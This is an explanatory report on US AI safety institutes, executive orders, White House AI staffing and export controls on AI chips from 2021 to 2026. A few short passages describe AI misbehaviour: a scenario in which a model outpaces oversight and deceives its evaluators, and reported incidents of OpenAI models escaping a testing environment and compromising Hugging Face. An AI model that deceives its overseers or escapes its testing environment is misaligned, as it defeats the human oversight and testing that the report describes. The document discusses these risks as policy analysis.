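# Government AI safety institutes and the national security side of US AI policy, 2021–2025

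## The agencies and legal instruments behind US policy on advanced AI

Several federal agencies, most of them older than the technology, make US policy on advanced AI, along with a few White House offices that coordinate them. Between 2021 and 2025, the executive branch introduced new measures for the most capable models: export controls on the chips used to train them, a requirement that developers report what they were building, an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and classified testing by the security agencies. President Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, cancelled some of these measures, renamed others, and in 2026 built a partly similar system of his own. Whether a measure survived depended a good deal on the kind of legal document that established it.

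### Frontier models and the worries about them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a frontier model from 2021 is well behind the frontier by 2026. Developers train such a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and computer code. The number of operations this takes is the model's compute. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so security officials care about theft of the weights.

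In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights), is trained on broad data, is useful in many contexts, and performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition, printed in the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, also covers a model that someone could easily modify to perform well at such tasks. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards. Biden gave three examples of the danger, which were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception.

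Most large programs contain undiscovered flaws, and finding one that an attacker can exploit has long taken scarce, skilled people. An attacker could use a model that does this work automatically against many targets at once. By 2026 this cyber risk had become the government's leading concern about advanced AI. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, provides for a classified process to decide which models qualify for government review based on their cyber capability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

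With biological and chemical weapons, the question is how much uplift a model provides, meaning how much it adds to what a person could do without it. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, warns that AI tools can cut the expertise, time, cost and number of attempts needed to make a biological weapon. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) notes that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. Evidence on capability has since given his warning more support. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says language models can give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, and reports that in controlled trials they gave significant uplift to people with modest scientific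 training. There is still a gap between such guidance and a working weapon, and the size of that gap is a large part of what government testers try to measure.

The nuclear worry is narrower because weapons-grade material is hard to get, and a chatbot does not change that. But US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. A company cannot easily check whether its model has derived some of this information, because its staff would have to know the secrets to recognize them.

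Another risk is that models act on their own. Wasil and colleagues built a scenario in which a company, under pressure from competitors, hands much of its research to its own model, progress outpaces oversight, and the model becomes able to deceive the people evaluating it. They called this plausible but did not claim it was likely. The officials in the scenario know of the risk but rank it below misuse and competition with China. Two years later, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentioned reports that OpenAI models had escaped a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The reported events fall far short of the scenario, but they make its first steps harder to dismiss.

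All of these worries are reasons for pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release. Much of that work is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses.

### The standing agencies

Two of the most important agencies are in the Commerce Department, but they have little in common. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a non-regulatory measurement and standards agency. Congress gave it an AI mandate in a law of January 1, 2021. Under that mandate, as set out in the United States Code, NIST supports technical standards, maintains a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and may sign research agreements with outside parties. Congress also authorized funding for the work, rising from $64 million in fiscal 2021 to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, but it must appropriate the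 money separately. The NIST unit that tests frontier models gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

That unit began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

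The other Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes and enforces export controls. It decides which goods, software and technical information need a license before they go to a foreign buyer, and it can penalize companies that ship without one.

The Energy Department runs the national laboratories and some of the government's largest supercomputers. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile and works to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, so its experts have the clearances and knowledge needed to test AI models for nuclear risks.

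The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified and military networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian government networks. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but its work with the private owners of power grids and water systems is mostly advice and help.

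Two White House bodies sit above these agencies but do not direct their daily work. The National Security Council (NSC) staff coordinates security policy for the president, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) does the same for science policy.

The current division of labor follows the agencies' old missions fairly closely. According to NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center handles unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Trump's June 2026 order put the NSA in charge of classified benchmarking. None of this was in place in January 2021, when no statute assigned any of these agencies to examine a company's model before release.

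### Five legal instruments, from hardest to easiest to undo

A statute is the most durable legal instrument. Enacting or repealing one requires both houses of Congress to pass a bill and the president to sign it, or two thirds of each house to override a veto. The AI provisions of January 2021 were part of a defense bill that Trump vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI, and they became law when Congress overrode the veto.

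Only Congress can replace a statutory definition, which limits what a president can do alone on AI policy. In September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the order covers letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. To define the new term, its drafters had to borrow the definition of "artificial intelligence" that Congress enacted in 2021. Trump also told his science adviser to propose legislative language for a new definition.

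Statutes still have weaknesses. Congress can give them an expiry date, and an administration can leave an office understaffed without any change to the law.

Agency rules rank below statutes. Congress delegates a power, and the agency uses it to write requirements that bind companies. Usually the agency must publish a draft, take comments and give reasons that a court can review, and it must go through much the same process to withdraw the rule. That can take a year or more. The main exception is export controls, which Congress exempted from most of this procedure, so BIS can issue or withdraw them quickly.

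An executive order is a president's written instruction to the agencies under him. It relies on powers the president already has under the Constitution or existing statutes, and it cannot appropriate money. In the closing section of Executive Order 14110, Biden made the order subject to applicable law and available funds and stated that it created no right enforceable in court against the government. The next president has the same authority over the agencies, so he can cancel the order without a vote in Congress. Trump did so on January 20, 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed the order.

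The AI Safety Institute could continue after the executive order associated with it was cancelled because NIST's own statute already allowed standards work and research agreements. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the institute's main role stayed more or less the same when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025.

A national security memorandum has much the same legal force as an executive order, but it is addressed mainly to the defense and intelligence agencies, and parts of it can be classified. Biden's memorandum of October 24, 2024, NSM-25, directed agencies to act "in line with Executive Order 14110" (White House, 2024). Trump rescinded that order on his first day in office and could have rescinded the memorandum then too, but he left it in force for more than sixteen months. On June 5, 2026, he rescinded it and signed his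 own memorandum, NSPM-11.

Voluntary agreements are the weakest of the five, and the government has relied on them most for access to models. A company agrees to show an agency its model, or to follow certain practices, and can usually stop at any time. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish results. The testing framework that followed from the June 2026 order is also voluntary. The White House finalized it in August but had not released the text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

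The latest example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, whose signatories include Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes it as voluntary and "morally binding". The companies promised internal monitoring teams, outside assessments and board committees to read the results. They have since agreed on dates, which are not legally binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists a deadline of December 31, 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and a target of January 31, 2027 for a first board review.

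Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on November 10, 2026 that would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that Trump's order, by contrast, expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

### What existed in January 2021

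The Biden administration inherited one AI statute and, within weeks, one very long list of recommendations.

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of the defense bill that became law on January 1, 2021. The act set four purposes, listed in the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) chapter: keeping US leadership in AI research, leading the world in trustworthy AI, preparing the workforce, and coordinating research among civilian, defense and intelligence agencies. It also required a National AI Initiative Office within the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to do the coordinating. OSTP set up the office days before Trump's first term ended, according to ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office*.

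The office had modest duties. Its director was to support an interagency committee and an outside advisory committee, act as the point of contact on federal AI work, run public outreach, and help agencies access the results of the research. Congress asked the interagency committee for a strategic plan within two years and limited the initiative to ten years. The advisory committee's topics included "progress toward artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with roughly human breadth. But the committee could only advise, and Congress assigned no one to measure that progress in a company's unreleased model.

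The recommendations came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created in 2018 and that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired. NSCAI published its *Final Report* on March 1, 2021, and a CNAS commentary, *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), welcomed it the same day. The commissioners' main fear was losing to China. In the report's executive summary, they asked for a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by 2026, and a lead of at least two generations over China in advanced chips. They also wanted allied export controls on chipmaking equipment and wanted biosecurity to become a top-tier national security priority.

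The NSCAI commissioners wrote at some length about testing. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, they worried that the government would buy or build AI that failed under pressure, and that soldiers and analysts would then refuse to use it. So they asked the Defense Department to build up its own testing and NIST to provide standards and metrics. The closest they came to outside scrutiny was a call for third-party testing centers, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation* (2021). These centers would test national security systems that could affect people in the United States, to protect privacy and fairness.

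Congress had provided a coordinator, and the commission had proposed a strategy for competition. But the government had no office to test private companies' frontier models for dangerous capabilities until it created US AISI almost three years later.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2021 | The National AI Initiative Act becomes law. NSCAI publishes its final report two months later. |
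| October 7, 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department announces US AISI within days. |
| October 24, 2024 | Biden signs NSM-25, on AI and national security. |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump takes office and rescinds Executive Order 14110. |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames US AISI as CAISI. |
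| June 2–5, 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary pre-release review, then replaces NSM-25 with NSPM-11. |
| September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "AI", and companies sign the White House accord. CAISI becomes CAISSI that autumn. |

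## White House offices that set AI policy

Because the powers to issue export rules and test models belong to the agencies, the job of White House staff is to get a dozen departments to agree on a text and then get the president or a cabinet secretary to sign it. Biden did this with a large staff and a hierarchy of committees. Trump cut the staff in 2025, and policy then depended more on who controlled the draft and who could reach the president directly.

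### From a staff paper to a signature

Under Biden, a security proposal usually began with a director at the National Security Council (NSC), a working-level job despite the title. The director wrote a paper, and a senior director presented it to officials from every agency with a stake. Any issues they could not settle went to the agencies' deputy heads, then to a meeting of cabinet secretaries chaired by National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, and finally to Biden.

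Each agency had to "clear" the text, either approving the wording or sending back changes. An executive order then went to the budget office and the Justice Department for review, and the White House staff secretary circulated it to the president's senior advisers before it went to him. The final steps were different for export rules, because the Commerce Department issues those itself.

Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI in the Biden White House from 2021 until the end of the administration, has given the fullest first-hand account of how it made AI policy. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview, he describes a small group that arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. Besides himself, he names Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. They wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. Several of them had published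 the argument for this by 2020, but the administration did not issue the export controls until October 2022.

Buchanan had imagined that someone, maybe the president, makes a decision and the government then carries it out. In one meeting, a colleague addressed him as "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory, but that the people in the room were dealing with practice. He says that in 2021 he did not know whom to call, how to run a meeting or how to assemble a coalition of agencies. He learned this largely from Chhabra.

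He thinks the delay was partly justified. The controls would cut China off from an important technology and cost Nvidia, then worth hundreds of billions of dollars, some of its sales, so he considers it fair that the proposal faced tough scrutiny. He wanted tighter controls than he got, and attributes the difference to the other concerns that someone in Sullivan's job has to balance. He credits Sullivan, Deputy Chief of Staff Bruce Reed and Biden with backing the group while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most people's attention.

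He worked on the policy he describes, is proud of it, and now advises Anthropic and other AI companies. He is still a good witness on the mechanics, partly because he volunteers what went wrong. He says the group picked a chip measurement in 2022 that it had to replace a year later, and that the office enforcing the controls never had enough money.

### The offices and who held them

| Office | Under Biden | Under Trump, from January 2025 |
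|---|---|---|
| National security adviser | Jake Sullivan | Mike Waltz until May 2025, then Marco Rubio, also secretary of state |
| Deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology | Anne Neuberger | No successor |
| NSC technology and national security directorate | Tarun Chhabra, senior director | David Feith, until April 2025 |
| OSTP director | Eric Lander; Alondra Nelson (performing the duties, 2022); Arati Prabhakar | Michael Kratsios |
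| National Cyber Director | Chris Inglis; Kemba Walden (acting); Harry Coker | Sean Cairncross, from August 2025 |
| White House chief of staff | Ron Klain; Jeff Zients from February 2023 | Susie Wiles |
| Budget office director | Shalanda Young | Russell Vought |
| Special adviser for AI | Ben Buchanan, from June 2023 | David Sacks (AI and crypto), gone by May 2026 |

Chhabra's directorate was the center of the security work, and the chip controls started there. Neuberger had her own NSC staff and spent much of her time on ransomware and foreign intrusions into American networks. She worked on AI mainly where it affected those issues. Congress had created a separate Office of the National Cyber Director in the same defense bill as the National AI Initiative Act. Its directors wrote the national cyber strategy but had a fairly small part in AI policy before 2026.

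OSTP, the White House science office, covered the widest range of subjects but had the least power. Dean Ball, who worked there under Trump in 2025, says in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that it controls no budget and no important choke point, and that in most administrations it ends up as the NSC's junior partner. His account draws on more than his own experience, since he consulted former OSTP staff from every administration back to Bill Clinton's second term.

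The chief of staff's office became involved in AI policy in 2023, and Buchanan's role changed with it. He became special adviser for AI that June, according to the Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024). Some biographies can give the impression that he had held that job since 2021, because they don't separate it from his earlier post as NSC director for technology and national security. The host described that earlier post when introducing him at CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), a public event at a Washington think tank. Buchanan did enter the White House in 2021, when Jason Matheny, then a senior technology adviser there, brought him in from Georgetown University under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, according to records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

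Buchanan worked on the chip controls as an NSC staffer with a narrow portfolio, and on the 2023 executive order as an adviser who could also work with the domestic agencies. He told ChinaTalk that he had more control in the second job, and that the government probably hired more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024. At the CSIS event he said that the government moved much faster when Zients cared about something. In September 2024, for example, Zients, Sullivan and the director of the National Economic Council called in the heads of AI, chip, data center and power companies to work out what was holding up construction. Staff then pressed agencies to process permits faster.

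Some AI matters fell outside Buchanan's job. He said he had not worked on the December 2024 controls on memory chips, and that the White House stayed out of investigations of particular companies. When the *Washington AI Network* host asked him about Microsoft's deal with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, he said the Commerce Department had led on it.

### Security and civil rights on separate tracks

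On October 4, 2022, the Biden administration's OSTP released the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was not legally binding. Three days later, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and companies that broke those rules risked prosecution.

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who ran OSTP for most of 2022, led the work on the Blueprint. Her team set out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services:

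- The system should be safe and effective.
- It should not discriminate.
- People should have protection against abusive data practices and a say over how others use their data.
- They should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them.
- Where appropriate, they should be able to opt out and reach a human being instead.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights focused on systems such as hiring software, tenant screening and hospital algorithms. It hardly covered chatbots, since it came out eight weeks before ChatGPT. It also included a disclaimer that its principles did not limit any lawful law enforcement, national security or intelligence activity, which left the security agencies out from the start.

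Unlike OSTP, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had the power to tell agencies what to do. On March 28, 2024, Young issued a memorandum, M-24-10, with binding rules for the government's own use of AI. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer. Before using AI in a way that could affect safety or rights, it had to assess the likely impact and test the system in realistic conditions. For uses that affected rights, it also had to look for discrimination and give people a way to contest a decision. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply or stop using the system, though they could get extensions and waivers. National security systems were also exempt from these rules. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that all of the thirty or so largest agencies had chief AI officers by June 2024. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Desouza, 2026) describes the council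 of these officers that coordinated the work.

The two tracks met in Executive Order 14110, which covered both weapons risks and discrimination in housing and health care. In it, Biden set up a White House AI Council chaired by Reed and made Sullivan and Reed jointly responsible for drafting a national security memorandum. Their draft was due by July 26, 2024, and Biden signed the memorandum, NSM-25, on October 24. The addressees of the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-25* (2024) include the budget office, OSTP, the chief of staff and the president's economic advisers, as well as the defense and intelligence chiefs. An accompanying framework gave the security agencies their own lists of prohibited and high-impact AI uses, along with testing and oversight rules much like OMB's. The framework was the civil rights track's main gain inside the security agencies, and it came three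 months before Biden left office.

It is harder to establish whether the tracks also competed, because the best accounts come from the security side. At the CSIS event, the host told Buchanan that a panelist thought the Blueprint and NSM-25 read like the work of different administrations. Buchanan answered that the same people had written them and that they were consistent. He supported the claim of consistency with a reasonable argument that safety rules let a technology spread faster, as they had with railroads and aviation. But in the same answer he credited Nelson's team with leading the Blueprint, so his claim that the same people wrote both documents was overstated.

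His emphasis also changed. In June 2024 he told the Washington AI Network that companies had committed to testing their models for bias and discrimination as well as security threats, and he talked at some length about health care algorithms that treated patients of color worse. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the administration had focused on national security and safety even in its voluntary arrangements.

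The tracks clearly differed in their leverage over companies. The security staff could use export law and, from 2023, the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. OSTP and OMB could direct or persuade agencies, but against companies they had to rely on existing civil rights law. Buchanan often pointed out that this law already covered discrimination by an AI system. The difference in leverage mattered a great deal after the change of president.

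### What moved, lapsed and survived in 2025

On his first day in office, Trump cancelled Executive Order 14110, which removed Biden's instructions but left in place whatever agencies had already done under them. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", to deal with those earlier actions. He declared it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and said that AI systems must be free of ideological bias.

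Trump's order told the science adviser, the AI and crypto adviser and the national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It gave OMB 60 days to revise its AI memoranda and the same three advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. Quite a lot of the agencies' work survived the review. A photo caption in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order as telling officials to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced models, which is broader than the order's text.

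David Sacks, a technology investor, was Trump's AI and crypto adviser. He had no department and worked as a special government employee, a part-time status capped at 130 days a year. His influence came from his access to Trump, which he kept after giving up the title. Sriram Krishnan, another investor, was the senior policy adviser on AI.

Within days of the inauguration, Kratsios's OSTP had the lead on drafting the action plan, and Ball wrote most of it. He explains in Statecraft that drafting matters so much in an office with no formal power because the drafter decides what to do when two agencies want opposite changes to a text. Ball also says that agency clearance of the accompanying executive orders did not take months. He complained, however, that some of the clearance requests he received from elsewhere in the government gave him two hours to respond and no background.

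Meanwhile, the NSC shrank. In early April 2025, Trump dismissed several of its staff, including Feith, the senior director for technology, after the activist Laura Loomer questioned their loyalty. Waltz left on May 1, and in late May Rubio reorganized the NSC and cut its staff sharply. OSTP took over by default the AI work it had shared with the NSC, and according to Ball, anything "vaguely AI-related" came to him.

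Ball thinks OSTP gained standing inside the White House but lost some in dealings with the departments, because a cabinet secretary can resist a science office on its own much more easily than the whole White House. He counted 25 or 30 people at OSTP when he left in August 2025, while former staff members estimate that it had about 150 under Biden. He argues that the smaller office did considerably more. It wrote plans quickly, but he told Lawfare that writing a plan and carrying it out take different skills, and that he lacked the second.

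The White House also became less involved in export rules. Biden's staff had been closely involved in shaping the chip controls. Ball says the White House and the Commerce Department still worked together under Trump, but the general attitude was that Commerce was responsible for its own rules.

Several posts and bodies lapsed. Trump did not replace Neuberger, whose post existed only because Biden had created it. Reed's AI Council ended with the executive order that had established it. The Blueprint, which was never binding and so did not need to be repealed, disappeared from the White House website.

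The Office of the National Cyber Director survived because it was created by statute. NSM-25 survived until June 2026. Perhaps more surprisingly, the OMB rules also lasted, in a reduced form. In April 2025 Vought replaced Young's memorandum with M-25-21, which kept the chief AI officers and their council. For "high-impact" uses, it also kept impact assessments, testing before use and a right of appeal, but it dropped the specific duties to look for and reduce discrimination. Desouza describes the new aim as faster adoption and expects uneven results across agencies.

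### The 2026 crisis and the Super Intelligence Force

In the spring of 2026, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find and exploit software flaws alarmed senior officials, and this smaller White House had no standing process for deciding who should respond. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stepped in. He was unhappy with the slow early response, and he and National Cyber Director Cairncross disagreed about who was responsible for what, according to E&E News' *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*.

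According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), by early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models, and officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. The drafting then stalled, and an industry source complained in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) that nobody wanted to improvise the process again for each new model.

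On May 20, the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony the next day for an executive order on AI. Trump called it off about three hours before the start. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out that he dropped the order after a few last-minute calls even though the draft already disclaimed any mandatory authority. One of the callers was Sacks, who was no longer in his job and told Trump that the industry feared the order would be too burdensome, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). Under Biden's committee system, someone in the government would normally have raised such an objection weeks earlier.

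On June 2, Trump signed a version, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up the review process. They had to consult the science adviser and the chief of staff, who was represented by Cairncross. This gave Cairncross a defined role, but Bessent's Treasury was among the agencies in charge.

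Mostly the same people handled the Commerce Department's restriction on Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists those who weighed in at the start: Cairncross, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, his export control chief Jeffrey Kessler, Staff Secretary Will Scharf, Deputy Chief of Staff Richard Walters and a policy aide, Walker Barrett. Later Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council argued for terms closer to what Sacks and the industry wanted. The government's own model testers seem to have examined the model days before it went offline, but their findings apparently had little influence. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames the administration's cuts to agencies, its contradictory views on regulation and its openness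 to outside interests. The canceled ceremony is good evidence for the last two. The cuts are a less obvious cause, since the NSC of 2022, which had far more staff, took well over a year to agree on chip controls.

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a coordinating body called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four holds any of the three White House posts that Trump put in charge of AI policy in January 2025.

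The force's job is to coordinate federal work on AI and to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Its first task is to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counted from the announcement, the deadline is the start of February 2027. The report is also supposed to recommend what responsibilities the federal government should have for AI, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

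Other departments have begun to coordinate with the force. The Justice Department set up its own task force in an October 13 memorandum and made it the main point of contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On December 3, Clayton's group met the six companies that had signed the White House accord, and they agreed on the first deadlines. Kratsios also attended, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

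## Export controls on chips and, later, on models

Biden's security staff first acted on advanced AI through a trade rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on October 7, 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. The rule restricted sales to China of the chips used to train models, but not the models themselves. In June 2026, the Commerce Department under Trump applied export control law to two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off for every customer.

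### The argument for controlling compute

Ben Buchanan and his colleagues at the NSC started from a 2020 finding by Dario Amodei and other researchers then at OpenAI that language models improve predictably as developers use more compute. In their experiments, each tenfold increase in compute cut a standard measure of prediction error by about a tenth. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that May, suggested that the pattern would hold at larger scale. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that these two results were enough to convince him and others who were about to join the administration. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American strategists should worry less about data and more about computing power.

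If capability depends on compute, a country that wants frontier models needs many specialized chips. A training run spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. Very few companies could supply this hardware. Nvidia designed most of it, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured nearly all of Nvidia's best chips, and TSMC relied on machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

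Chips are also easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. People can copy datasets and memorize algorithms, but a data center needs large amounts of hardware that someone has to make, sell and ship. The group therefore concluded that chips were the ingredient a government could control.

The weakest part of the argument for chip controls is the claim that limiting a country's compute limits its AI capability. Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from fewer chips, so a country that cannot buy the best hardware can still match last year's best models. A chip ban therefore delays a rival, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts.

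The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) emphasized other reasons in public. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes a Chinese military using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up its decisions, and improve its radar and signals intelligence. BIS also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It could point to specific cases of military use, such as the use of American processors by China's National University of Defense Technology in two supercomputers that US officials believed were involved in nuclear weapons work.

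According to Buchanan, the drafters' justification covered nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other uses of the chips "before even considering really powerful AI systems". He maintains that all of it was true and that the policy made sense even for someone who expected nothing dramatic from AI, though he and his colleagues did expect something dramatic. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security was more open about AI. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) said that China wanted the chips for AI models that would help it surpass the American military.

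### How the 2022 rule worked

BIS set two numerical tests, and a chip needed a license for China only if it met both.

The performance test multiplies how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold was 4,800. Chips run faster when they work with shorter numbers, so multiplying by the number of bits puts different number formats on the same scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts.

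The interconnect test measured how quickly a chip could exchange data with other chips, excluding ordinary working memory. The threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions. Because a chip had to meet both tests, the rule covered the chips that companies connect by the thousand but not a fast gaming card with slow links.

BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most applications, meaning it would refuse a license unless the applicant showed a good reason to grant one. It expected about 1,600 more applications a year.

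The chip controls would have achieved little without the foreign direct product rule. Nvidia is based in California, but TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan, and an ordinary US export rule might not cover a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over a foreign-made item if it was made directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment was made with such technology. For advanced computing, the item must also meet the chip thresholds or fall into one of a few related categories, and the seller must know that it is going to China or into a computer bound for China. Since practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software, BIS could control nearly every advanced chip, including those that Chinese companies designed and paid foreign factories to make.

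The rest of the package dealt with chipmaking and supercomputers. BIS restricted advanced chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a license before helping a Chinese factory make the most advanced chips, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. It also controlled parts for any Chinese supercomputer above 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet. Finally, it extended a foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organizations on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties subject to special license requirements.

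The equipment controls took effect the same day and the chip controls two weeks later, and BIS took public comments only afterwards. BIS had moved even faster with Nvidia, telling the company by letter in late August 2022 that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Officials call this an "is-informed" letter because it informs one company of a requirement that no published rule yet contains.

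### The A100, the A800 and the 2023 revision

Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, can perform 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to the company's specifications. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just over the performance threshold. The chip's links carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the interconnect threshold. The A100 met both tests, so Nvidia needed a license to sell it in China.

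Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same computing power as the A100 but links that were a third slower. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia made a similar variant of the H100, called the H800. The A800 still scored 4,992 for performance, but it fell below the interconnect threshold and so needed no license. Engineers can partly make up for the slower links by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention in early 2025, on about 2,000 H800s.

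On October 17, 2023, BIS announced a revision that dropped the interconnect test, making a score of 4,800 enough to bring a chip under the controls. This change covered the A800. By itself, though, it would still have let buyers avoid the rule by getting the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard describes in *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*.

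BIS dealt with this by adding performance density, the performance score divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. As Akin Gump's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors* explains, a chip now also fell under the main control if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The A100 scores 4,992 and measures 826 square millimeters, so its density is about 6.04. If Nvidia had cut the design in half, each half would have scored only 2,496, well under 4,800, but it would still have needed a license because performance and area would have shrunk together, leaving the density at 6.04.

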